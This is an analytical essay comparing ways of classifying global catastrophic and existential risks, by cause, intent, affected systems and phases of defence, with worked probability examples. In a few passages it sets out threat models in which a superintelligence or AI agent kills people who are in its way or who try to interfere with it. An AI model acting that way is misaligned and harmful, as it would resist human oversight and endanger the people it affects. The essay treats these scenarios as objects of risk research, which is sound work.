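Natural hazards also have a long record. Craters show how often large asteroids have hit the Earth, and telescopes show how many are still nearby. For supervolcanoes, the 2008 book gives a rate of at least one super-eruption every 50,000 years. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord put the chance of one at about 1 in 200 per century, or one every 20,000 years. The two rates differ by a factor of 2.5, which is close agreement for this field. At Ord's rate, humans have lived through about ten super-eruptions. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from one much lower, at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

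Ord also uses the record to estimate all natural risks together. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, then

chance of surviving so far = (1 − r)²⁰⁰⁰

If the risk were 1 per cent per century, humanity's chance of surviving this long would be about 1 in 540 million. At 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be 37 per cent, so survival would not be surprising. Ord concludes that the total natural risk is probably below about 1 in 2,000 per century. A somewhat higher figure is still possible, since a risk three times as large would leave a 5 per cent chance of survival.

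The calculation covers natural hazards that nobody has discovered. Scientists learned about gamma-ray bursts only because American satellites watching for Soviet nuclear tests kept detecting flashes from other galaxies. A list of natural hazards written before that discovery would have omitted the bursts, although humanity had already been surviving them.

One objection is that anyone able to make this calculation must belong to a species that survived, however dangerous its planet. Bostrom and Ćirković warn in their introduction against inferring low risk from survival. Ord answers with an argument from Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. If each century carried a 50 per cent risk, a species that evolved ten centuries sooner would be about a thousand times more likely to be alive now. Nearly all observers would therefore live on the planets where intelligence arose earliest. If equally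 habitable planets formed long before the Earth, humans are not among those early observers, and the risk cannot be that high.

The argument works only for risks that have not changed over time, as Ord acknowledged in RNZ's *What is the greatest threat to humanity?*. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so even if they carried a 50 per cent risk of extinction per century, humanity would have had a better than even chance of surviving to the present day. Bostrom and Ćirković see no rigorous way to estimate the probability of a serious biological attack by terrorists in the next decade, but they refuse to ignore such risks because doing so would leave out many of the largest. The natural class is therefore useful because its risks are roughly constant, not simply because people didn't cause them.

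### Nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts

Bostrom and Ćirković count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars. One that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars does not qualify, and they leave the cases in between undecided. That threshold concerns size, as does the scope and severity grid in the same introduction, but they arranged the book by cause. Eight background chapters come first, followed by thirteen on particular risks:

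| Part | Subjects of the chapters |
|---|---|
| Risks from nature | Supervolcanoes; comets and asteroids; supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares and cosmic rays |
| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change; plagues and pandemics; AI; physics experiments; social collapse |
| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

The editors call the division "for convenience only" and admit they often had to place risks fairly arbitrarily. An earthquake is a natural event, but people choose how to build and whether to live near a fault line. The number of deaths from a nuclear bomb depends partly on wind and rain. Famine has changed class because drought was once its main cause, and now wars and market failures often are.

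Social collapse fits the scheme worst. The economist Robin Hanson's chapter describes how a disaster can spread through society as judges start taking bribes, people stop investing because they expect theft, and banks fail. Either an asteroid or a human mistake could set this off, so collapse is closer to an outcome than a cause. Nanotechnology also fits awkwardly. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder's chapter on it is among those on hostile acts, but they also worry about the accidental release of weapons and about tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the biosphere.

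The editors put the AI chapter, by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the unintended consequences. This suits his argument, which is mainly about well-meaning developers. They might give a superintelligence a goal that sounds good but would be terrible if achieved, which Yudkowsky calls philosophical failure. Or they might choose a good goal but fail to build it in correctly, which he calls technical failure. The remedy is to learn how to give a machine safe goals before learning how to make it superintelligent. If AI were listed among the hostile acts, readers would be more likely to think of treaties and guards, which would not prevent an honest mistake.

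The placement has two drawbacks. It draws attention away from people who would use AI as a weapon, a case that later AI schemes based on intent keep separate. It is also based only on the developers' intentions. A superintelligence might destroy humanity deliberately, as a step towards its goal, even though no human had intended harm.

### The twelve risks and Ord's three classes

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks with infinite impact*, used four classes. They wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation, which looks for ways to strengthen global governance. By "infinite impact" they meant that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The executive summary, the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, defines the classes as follows:

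- **Current** risks threaten humanity now because of its economic and technological development. They are extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic and global system collapse.
- **Exogenic** risks are events whose basic probability is beyond human control, although people can reduce the damage. They are major asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.
- **Emerging** risks come from developments that could cause a catastrophe but could also help with the current risks. They are synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and unknown consequences.
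- **Global policy** risk has one member, bad global governance in the future.

Pamlin and Armstrong included a risk only if people could affect its probability or its impact, so they left out nearby gamma-ray bursts, which the 2008 book covers in part of a chapter. Leaving them out is sensible for a list meant to prompt action, but it means nobody could add up the entries to find the total risk.

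Only "exogenic" describes an origin. "Current" and "emerging" suggest when a risk arises, though an asteroid impact is as current a risk as a pandemic. "Global policy" refers to a response, since the danger is that governments will adopt destructive policies to deal with the other risks. The definition of "emerging" doesn't depend on dates, so AI will still meet it when AI is no longer new. Nuclear technology arguably meets it too, because reactors can replace fossil fuels.

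In *The Precipice*, Ord divides risks into natural, anthropogenic (human-caused) and future ones. The natural risks are asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars. The anthropogenic risks are nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage. The future risks include pandemics, AI that does not share human goals, and dystopias. People would largely create the future risks too, so these differ from the anthropogenic risks mainly in timing.

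The three schemes place the main hazards as follows:

| Hazard | Bostrom and Ćirković | Pamlin and Armstrong | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, supervolcano | Nature | Exogenic | Natural |
| Climate change | Unintended consequences | Current | Anthropogenic |
| Nuclear war | Hostile acts | Current | Anthropogenic |
| Naturally arising pandemic | Unintended consequences | Current | Future |
| Engineered pathogen | Hostile acts | Emerging | Future |
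| AI | Unintended consequences | Emerging | Future |
| Nanotechnology | Hostile acts | Emerging | Future |
| World tyranny | Hostile acts | Global policy | Future |

Every scheme groups asteroids with supervolcanoes, but pandemics are the hardest to place. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, classes pandemics with asteroids as risks from nature. A reviewer for Undark (2020) likewise pointed out that pathogens would exist in a world without people. Ord's section on pandemics in *Future risks* (2020) covers the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, but also considers how biotechnology might produce something worse.

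Ord has a good reason for not classing even naturally arising diseases as natural risks. In *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios*, which CuencaHighLife republished, he observes that the human population is now a thousand times larger than for most of history, which gives new diseases far more chances to arise. Farmers keep huge numbers of unhealthy animals close to people, and crowded cities help infections spread. The 2,000-century record is therefore weak evidence about the present risk, and someone who classed pandemics as natural might wrongly use it to dismiss them.

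The division between natural and human causes also supports Ord's priorities. He told Axios, in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), that most effort should go to present and future human-caused risks. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. According to Fodor (2020), a critic of these estimates, about ten percentage points of that come from AI and three from engineered pandemics. The total is more than 300 times Ord's ceiling for natural risk. Ord bases the ceiling on a long record but the total mostly on judgement, so the ratio is only as reliable as that judgement.

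### Intent as a further division

Ord puts nuclear weapons and climate change in the same class, as do Pamlin and Armstrong, although nuclear weapons are built to destroy and climate change is an unintended effect of industry. Torres separates the two, with one class for accidental by-products of industry, such as climate change and biodiversity loss, and another for the misuse and abuse of advanced technologies. A disaster in the second class requires both a tool and an agent, meaning any entity that can choose its own actions. Torres thinks researchers have studied the tools closely and neglected the agents. A peaceful species with many world-destroying weapons might be safer than a warlike one with only one.

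Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. To cause extinction on purpose, an agent must be willing to die and must also want everybody else dead. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. Torres nevertheless includes states among five kinds of agent, because some might cause a permanent loss short of extinction:

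1. A superintelligence might destroy humanity simply because people were in its way.
2. Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances, like the two students who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999.
3. Ecoterrorists might want to save other species from humans, or to end industrial civilisation.
4. Religious terrorists include apocalyptic groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.
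5. Rogue states might impose a lasting world tyranny.

There is little evidence that any human group would press the button. Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. Aum Shinrikyo expected its own members to survive the coming war, and the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died in 1997 killed only themselves. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed it, but someone who hates his schoolmates may not hate all of humanity. The argument is stronger when it rests on how many people might have the button, because if enough people had it, only one of them would need to press it.

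Torres also objects that writers usually treat superintelligence as a dangerous technology rather than as an agent. Under this typology, Yudkowsky's well-meaning developers made an error, and the machine they built is itself an agent. If programmers made it hostile on purpose, they would count as dangerous agents too. A single disaster can therefore involve two agents with different intentions.

Motives and aims can also vary independently. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, adds four possible goals, which are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. An ecoterrorist might want to destroy civilisation or to cause extinction, and the two goals would call for different weapons. Torres also discusses the researcher Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom", which raises the question of who would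 be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened. The answer might be a government or company that built something dangerous without wanting anyone dead. Torres recommends studying both these actors and those who intend harm, which seems right, since a cult can only misuse a technology that somebody else has developed.

### Technologies that make a world vulnerable

Torres begins with agents and the tools they might use, whereas Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), begins with technologies and asks what people would do with them. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, but regards this as an open question.

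"By default" refers to what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic condition. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely. Most care a good deal about their own interests, but an "apocalyptic residual" would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is more than a billion people, over a hundred times the 10 million deaths in the 2008 book.

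He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, by which he means ways that a technology could expose civilisation to devastation:

- **Type-0**: a technology has a hidden risk, and people who expect it to be beneficial cause devastation by accident. In his example, a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole planet into "strange matter".
- **Type-1**: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
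- **Type-2a**: powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. In "safe first strike", either of two nuclear powers could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, so each is tempted to strike first.
- **Type-2b**: a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In "worse global warming", ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3.

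A simple product shows how Types 1, 2a and 2b differ:

expected harm = number of actors able to act × share who do × harm from each act

In Type-1, very many people can cause mass destruction, and a tiny share do. If a million people could make a bomb and one in 10,000 used it, they could destroy a hundred cities. In Type-2a, only a few governments can cause such destruction, but ordinary motives such as fear make it likely that one will. In Type-2b, many people can act and a large share do, but each does little harm. Bostrom thinks that full protection against Type-1 would require worldwide surveillance, whereas the risk of a safe first strike, a Type-2a case, calls for better ways to settle international disputes.

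Bostrom worries more about some technologies than about others that are equally hard to use, because they could do more harm per act. If making one small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one success would cause a global catastrophe.

Bostrom classes a disaster as a Type-0 accident only if the people involved would still have gone ahead had they been able to coordinate. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Bostrom imagines a similar error in the earlier calculation that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere, and calls the resulting disaster "Castle Bravissimo". This looks like Type-0. If the scientists had known of a 1 per cent risk, however, and had gone ahead because they feared that Germany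 would get the bomb first, rivalry would be part of the cause, which points to Type-2a.

Hanson replied to an early version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to cases like easy nukes, and he warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's four main examples are all imaginary, so they explain the types well but cannot show whether technology is increasing this vulnerability. The types leave out asteroids and other hazards that don't depend on technology, so they can supplement a general classification but not replace one.

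### Three hard cases

A virus might pass from a bat to a farmer and then reach every continent by aircraft within weeks. Bostrom and Ćirković class pandemics as unintended consequences because human activity speeds the spread of a natural virus. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Apocalypse Next* (2024) instead has a separate class of "exacerbated or accelerated natural risks" alongside continuing natural ones. This mixed class suits the virus well, but it is hard to limit. Earthquakes might belong there too, since people make them deadlier by building on fault lines.

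A nuclear war could also begin by mistake. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The 2008 book covers this incident under hostile acts. That category fits the weapons, which governments built to threaten each other, but not the error that nearly launched them. Even leaders who launched the weapons deliberately might not intend the famine that could follow. Anyone sorting risks by intention has to decide whether to apply that test to the building of the weapons, their launch or the final result.

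Laboratory leaks raise a similar problem. Australian researchers once added a gene to a mousepox virus, hoping to make the animals sterile, but the virus killed them all, including vaccinated ones. If a human virus altered in the same way escaped, the research would be peaceful and the release accidental. Yet the 2008 book lists its chapter on biotechnology, which includes laboratory accidents, under hostile acts. Torres would call the leak an agential error, as he would a cult releasing its weapon too early. It may also be impossible to tell which class a case belongs to. In 2020 Ord wrote that nobody yet knew where Covid-19 had come from. Anyone sorting by cause has to leave such a case open, even when everyone agrees about the damage.

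### Coding causes on two dimensions

Defenders of sorting by cause can reply that these cases defeat only a single list of classes. A classifier could record where the hazard came from separately from what released or spread it:

| Origin of the hazard | Natural trigger | Unintended human act | Deliberate human act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Asteroid impact | Air travel spreads a wild virus | Terrorists release a wild virus |
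| Human-made | Storm damages a nuclear plant | Engineered virus leaks; false alarm starts a nuclear war | Planned nuclear first strike |

The table gives each hard case a place and shows its mixed origin. It also shows a combination that the three-part division tends to hide, a human-made hazard with a natural trigger. For example, *Global catastrophic risk 2024* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2024) warns that rising seas and extreme weather threaten nuclear facilities.

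This is a good defence, and six combinations are still easy to use. But "unintended" remains too broad. It covers both the Castle Bravo scientists, who did not foresee the size of the explosion, and drivers who know that their cars warm the planet. Dividing it into foreseen and unforeseen harm would help, and the origin classes of Owen Cotton-Barratt and co-authors make a similar distinction.

Longer chains of causes are harder to classify. Torres cites a 2015 study that linked climate change to a record drought in Syria, and the drought to the civil war that began in 2011. Islamic State gained strength in that war. If such a group released a pathogen, the release would be classified as deliberate under the two dimensions, and the drought would not appear.

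## Sorting by stage and by failed system

Classifying catastrophes by stage means tracing the damage from where it starts to how far it spreads, and sorting cases by how they got past each point where people might have stopped them. This is useful in practice because it shows where people could still intervene, even against a hazard that nobody can prevent, such as a volcanic eruption.

The approach also works when the cause is unknown, as it was for Covid-19 in 2020. Infected travellers were clearly carrying the disease across borders, and health officials needed to know this much more urgently than where it came from.

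*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, argues that many classifications concentrate on the end state and neglect how hazards escalate. Stauffer and colleagues think studying escalation could reveal "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or halt a disaster's growth. They started from a UN catalogue of 302 hazards and, with the help of 254 survey responses from experts, picked ten that could escalate globally, including volcanic gases, pandemics, harmful algal blooms, infrastructure disruption and international armed conflict. They find that these hazards have very different causes but share traits, such as spreading by themselves and overwhelming the usual capacity to respond. Because the selection relies heavily on expert opinion and leaves out asteroid impacts, it is more useful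 as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the dangers.

Some AI researchers reason the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends modelling how a risk develops into harm, so that analysts can identify specific measures to take along the pathway.

### Critical systems, global spread and failed prevention

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, covers disasters that could kill a significant portion of humanity, including those that would leave no survivors. It classifies each scenario by the critical systems damaged, how that damage spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it.

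A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in seven levels, from lowest to highest: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. The higher levels depend on the lower ones, since a person cannot live without working organs, or an organ without working cells. Failures at the lower levels therefore threaten survival directly. Systems at the top, such as agriculture and health care, keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. Their failure could do more harm than the disturbance that caused it, for example if a long loss of water and electricity led to social unrest.

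The groups contain 45 systems, by a later count. They overlap, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the processes affecting ocean acidity are hard to separate from the water, carbon and sulphur cycles.

A failure in one region seldom amounts to a global catastrophe. If crops fail in one country, others can send food. Avin and colleagues therefore treat spread as a separate dimension, with three groups of mechanisms:

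- **Natural global scale**: an event is so large that it affects the whole planet directly, or winds and ocean currents carry dust or toxins around the world.
- **Anthropogenic networks**: human connections carry the damage, as when an epidemic passes through airports or a cyberattack shuts down power plants in many countries.
- **Replicators**: the threat copies itself. A replicator can be biological, like a bacterium, digital, like a computer worm, or cultural, like an ideology.

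Mechanisms from different groups often work together. A modern pandemic combines a biological replicator with the air transport network, and ocean currents could greatly speed the spread of a virus that infects several species of fish. Ideas can also spread a danger before any physical damage occurs. If instructions for making a pathogen circulate online, an accidental or malicious release could happen wherever somebody has followed them.

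The third dimension covers human failures at four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond-institutional. Short-term thinking affects individuals and institutions, while unresolved political conflicts prevent governments from cooperating. Avin and colleagues use the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident to show how failures combine. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, people moved between the industry and its regulator, and groupthink worsened these problems. Avin and colleagues do not try to make the categories in this dimension complete or mutually exclusive.

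They work two scenarios through all three dimensions:

| Dimension | Asteroid impact | Pandemic from a laboratory release |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | The food system, because dust blocks sunlight | Anatomical systems, among others |
| Global spread | The dust cloud travels around the world | The pathogen replicates, with help from human networks, air and water |
| Failure of prevention or mitigation | Nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid | Researchers lack skill or misjudge the risk; the laboratory has bad incentives or too few staff; outside monitoring and enforcement are too weak |

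The pandemic column shows what the third dimension adds. A pandemic that began because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases could damage the same systems and spread in the same ways, differing only in the failures that led to it. Tightening laboratory rules in response would not correct those failures.

### Recurring problems and gaps

Avin and colleagues compared eight scenarios: an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the sudden end of a geoengineering programme that had been cooling the planet. For each, they marked which critical systems it would probably damage and by which mechanism the harm would probably spread.

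The clearest overlap was among asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war, all of which could block sunlight for years and cause mass starvation. Schemes based on cause separate nuclear war from the two natural hazards, so their readers could easily miss that one programme might help with all three. Avin and colleagues suggest developing ways to produce food without photosynthesis. They also identify three problems that could arise from a range of threats: controlling the spread of dangerous technologies, keeping society running while people avoid contact, and protecting digital systems against error and malice.

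A measure's priority depends on how many scenarios it would help in, how likely those scenarios are, how well it works and what it costs. A food programme that would help after three very unlikely disasters could be worth less than a cheap precaution against one likely disaster.

The gaps they found are mostly in preparation for new technologies. Natural pandemics already have the World Health Organization and a large research community, but in 2018 the institutions for emerging technologies were only beginning to form. Ordinary disaster policy relies on recovery, compensation and rebuilding, and assumes there will be time to react and another chance afterwards. Researchers had also not yet worked out how much disturbance each critical system could safely take.

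Avin and colleagues hope that unfamiliar combinations will lead researchers to dangers nobody has thought of. Combining each of the 45 systems with one of the three groups of spread mechanisms and one of the four levels of failure gives 540 possibilities, not counting scenarios that involve several of each. Many will make no sense, and Avin and colleagues accept that even a complete search could miss something. More immediately, researchers studying a new threat can use its place in the scheme to see which disciplines they need to consult.

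Human failures are the dimension that matters most for intervention, but also the least developed. Avin and colleagues left them out of their table of systems and spread mechanisms. Including them would have meant dividing each scenario into many narrower ones, as with the two kinds of pandemic, and they proposed that experts from different fields do this together.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, argue that researchers have not widely adopted this scheme or similar ones, that the schemes are cut off from relevant work on systemic risk, and that they do not show how much a given event or system adds to the total risk. The last is a serious limitation, because the table counts how many of the eight scenarios threaten each system but does not show how likely those scenarios are.

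### Three phases and three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use a shorter sequence and connect it to probabilities. They begin with the observation that unprecedented events happen constantly, many of them harmful, yet almost none pose any real risk of extinction. Their explanation is that humanity has three layers of defence, one for each phase of a disaster:

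| Phase | Question | Defence layer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | How does the damage start? | Prevention |
| Scaling | How does it become a global catastrophe? | Response |
| Endgame | How does it reach everyone? | Resilience |

Prevention works partly because people tend to abandon activities that visibly hurt them. Response means containing the damage before it becomes global, and includes preparations made in advance. Resilience comes from people living scattered across the planet, some out of contact for months or with several years of stored food. The boundaries are loose, since one activity can help at more than one stage.

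**Origin.** A natural risk begins outside human control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide all others by how many people it takes to start the damage, and by what those people know and intend:

| | Few people | Many people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not foreseen | Unseen risk: an experiment in high-energy physics goes wrong | Latent risk: builders use asbestos before anyone knows it is harmful |
| Harm foreseen but not intended | Accident risk: an engineered pathogen escapes despite precautions | Commons risk: countries fail to cut their emissions together |
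| Harm intended | Malicious risk: terrorists release a virus | Conflict risk: nations go to war |

This grid puts the Castle Bravo scientists in a different class from drivers who know about global warming. The line between few and many people is very imprecise, somewhere between 100,000 and a million, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think most plausible risks fall well to one side of it.

Each class needs its own kind of prevention. Astronomers can look for asteroids, and regular searches for new dangers may uncover unseen and latent risks. Fail-safe designs and compulsory insurance can reduce accidents, and treaties may help with commons and conflict risks. Holding people responsible for harm makes them more careful but also gives them a reason to hide what went wrong.

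**Scaling.** The class depends on how much damage has occurred by the time people can first respond, and how it grows after that:

- **Large** risks are already global. An asteroid strike leaves no smaller stage at which to contain it.
- **Leverage** risks grow enormously in one or a few steps, as when a handful of officials can start a nuclear war. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step could prevent most of the damage.
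- **Cascading** risks grow through many moderate steps, like an epidemic. They usually give people more chances to respond, and acting early helps most.

Some cascades are harder to stop because they undermine cooperation, go unnoticed at first, or move too fast. A disease with a long incubation period can spread widely before doctors recognise it. A cascade may also disable the response, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

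**Endgame.** A global catastrophe can cause extinction directly, by killing everyone, or indirectly, by leaving survivors unable to sustain the species:

- **Ubiquity** risks are everywhere people could plausibly be, like a deadly burst of gamma rays.
- **Vector** risks go wherever people go, because people carry them. A pandemic is the usual example.
- **Agency** risks involve someone, or some machine, that deliberately tries to reach everybody.
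- **Habitat** risks ruin the environment that people need, for instance by preventing crops from growing for many years.
- **Capability** risks destroy an ability that society needs in the long run. Survivors of a collapse might never rebuild, and might then die out in a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could have avoided.

The first three of these are direct and the last two indirect, but some cases are near the boundary. A disease that killed 99.9999 per cent of people would leave about 8,000 alive out of 8 billion, so strictly speaking it could cause extinction only indirectly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the disease would still need a way to reach almost everyone, so the analysis of direct risks remains useful.

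Every scenario belongs to one class in each phase. They give five examples:

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
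| Unexpectedly rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

It helps to classify scenarios instead of hazards because the two nuclear wars need different measures. Better warning systems might prevent the war that starts with a false alarm, and food reserves might get people through the winter. Diplomacy would be more useful before the war that escalates from a conventional one, and preserving tools and technical knowledge would matter more afterwards.

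Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard their scheme and Avin's as complementary. Theirs has only 15 classes across the three phases, so it is much quicker to use, but it does not identify which crops, cables or hospitals would fail. They note that natural and engineered pandemics may need different policies even if both damage the same systems and spread in the same way. Avin's third dimension could also distinguish the two, but someone would first have to fill it in.

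### Multiplying the three probabilities

A risk has to get past all three layers to cause extinction. For a particular risk over a particular period, such as the rest of this century, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write:

p = c × g × e

Here p is the probability of extinction, c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global given that it has happened, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

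Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an engineered virus has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, that such a catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of becoming global, and that a global one has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.06 per cent. Halving the failure probability of any one layer halves the total:

| | c | g | e | p |
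|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 30% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Better prevention | 10% | 30% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Better response | 20% | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Better resilience | 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

In this table, better prevention and better resilience reduce the risk of extinction equally, although prevention removes ten percentage points and resilience only half a point. If prevention improved by only half a point, from 20 to 19.5 per cent, the risk of extinction would fall by 2.5 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times each probability can be halved with the money available, and ignoring how many percentage points it falls.

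This rule is useful because the individual probabilities are so uncertain, especially the last one. *Extinction of the human species* found it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. If the true value of e in the example were a hundred times smaller, p would be too, but halving e would still halve p. Decision-makers would still need reason to believe that a shelter or food reserve would halve e.

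Under this rule, it can be best to spend nothing on a layer. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and there may be no affordable way to make that much less likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and on food production.

Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, they expect spending on all of them to be best, because each layer becomes harder to improve once the cheap measures are in place. Suppose that halving the risk through any one layer costs 1 billion dollars the first time, 2 billion the second and 4 billion the third. Spending 7 billion on prevention alone buys three halvings, which cuts the risk to an eighth. The same money could buy two halvings in each of two layers and one in the third, for a total of five, which cuts the risk to one thirty-second.

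A budget of only 1 billion would pay for a single halving, so there would be no reason to divide it. Costs may also differ between layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend defence in depth mainly when the budget is large, and they do not say how to divide money between different risks.

Their advice is also based only on the risk of extinction. Stopping a pandemic at the start saves the millions or billions of people who would have died even if humanity survived, whereas a shelter for a few thousand survivors does not. Anyone who gives substantial weight to these deaths has a reason to spend more on prevention than the formula suggests.

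### When the layers fail together

The formula is still correct if the three layers tend to fail together, because g and e are conditional probabilities. But it is misleading when analysts estimate each layer on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the century is equally likely to be cooperative or hostile, and that each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a cooperative century and a 50 per cent chance in a hostile one. Each layer then has a 30 per cent chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three chances together gives a 2.7 per cent chance that all three fail. The correct figure is the average of 0.1³ and 0.5³, which is 6.3 per cent.

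Halving one of the probabilities also becomes a less dependable way to halve the risk of extinction. A prevention programme that worked perfectly in the cooperative century and not at all in the hostile one would reduce c from 30 to 25 per cent, but the risk of extinction only from 6.3 to 6.25 per cent, because the other layers would probably have contained the catastrophes it stopped.

The layers are likely to share weaknesses. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the control of AI systems from recovery after a catastrophe, but warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. A government that lost its communications network might be unable to contain an emergency or organise the recovery.

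Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their calculation leaves out interactions between the layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might help the response but delay research on a treatment, which would weaken resilience. They might also make terrorism harder.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat shared weaknesses separately, as risk factors. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe without itself being one. A regional war, for example, may never become global but can damage the cooperation that many defences need. The Syrian drought and civil war could also count as risk factors. One catastrophe can also be a risk factor for the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two aircraft. An attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion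 prevented staff from keeping taxiing aircraft apart from those taking off.

They leave open whether it is better to work on particular risks, whole classes of risk or risk factors. *Extinction of the human species* offers some support for the broader approach, arguing that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well would be better prepared for one that threatened extinction. However, preparations for different catastrophes can conflict. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience, found no place on Earth that is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia did well across the widest range of scenarios, partly because of its isolation, but it would still depend on trade and international cooperation. A country that cut itself off to keep out a disease might run short of imported medicines and spare parts.

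### Adversaries and other outcomes

An intelligent adversary, unlike a natural hazard, can deliberately make all three layers fail together. A terrorist group could wait until hospitals are full to release a virus, attack several cities at once, spread false advice and then look for the survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise part of this problem, observing that someone carrying out an agency risk could anticipate plans for survival and act against them.

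Their classes still divide the adversary's behaviour between phases. "Malicious" describes how the damage starts and "agency" describes how it reaches the last survivors, but none of the scaling classes refers to intent. If one group planned the whole sequence, the classification would therefore record its plan as three separate facts. Avin and colleagues include weaponised AI and deliberate cyberattacks among their examples, but their third dimension describes the defenders' mistakes rather than the attacker's strategy.

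Defences may also work less well when somebody is trying to defeat them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest continuously staffed underground refuges against both vector and agency risks. A sealed refuge could keep out a virus indefinitely, but an adversary who knew its location could attack it. Secrecy would help, as would having many refuges of different kinds. An analyst could still use the formula, but would have to assume when estimating g and e that the adversary has studied the plans.

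Outcomes short of extinction are a larger problem for both typologies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly exclude other existential risks. A permanent collapse is close to their capability class, but they count it only if it eventually leads to extinction. Avin and colleagues include disasters that leave survivors, but they look for damage to systems that keep people alive, and a world tyranny might leave systems such as farms and hospitals working.

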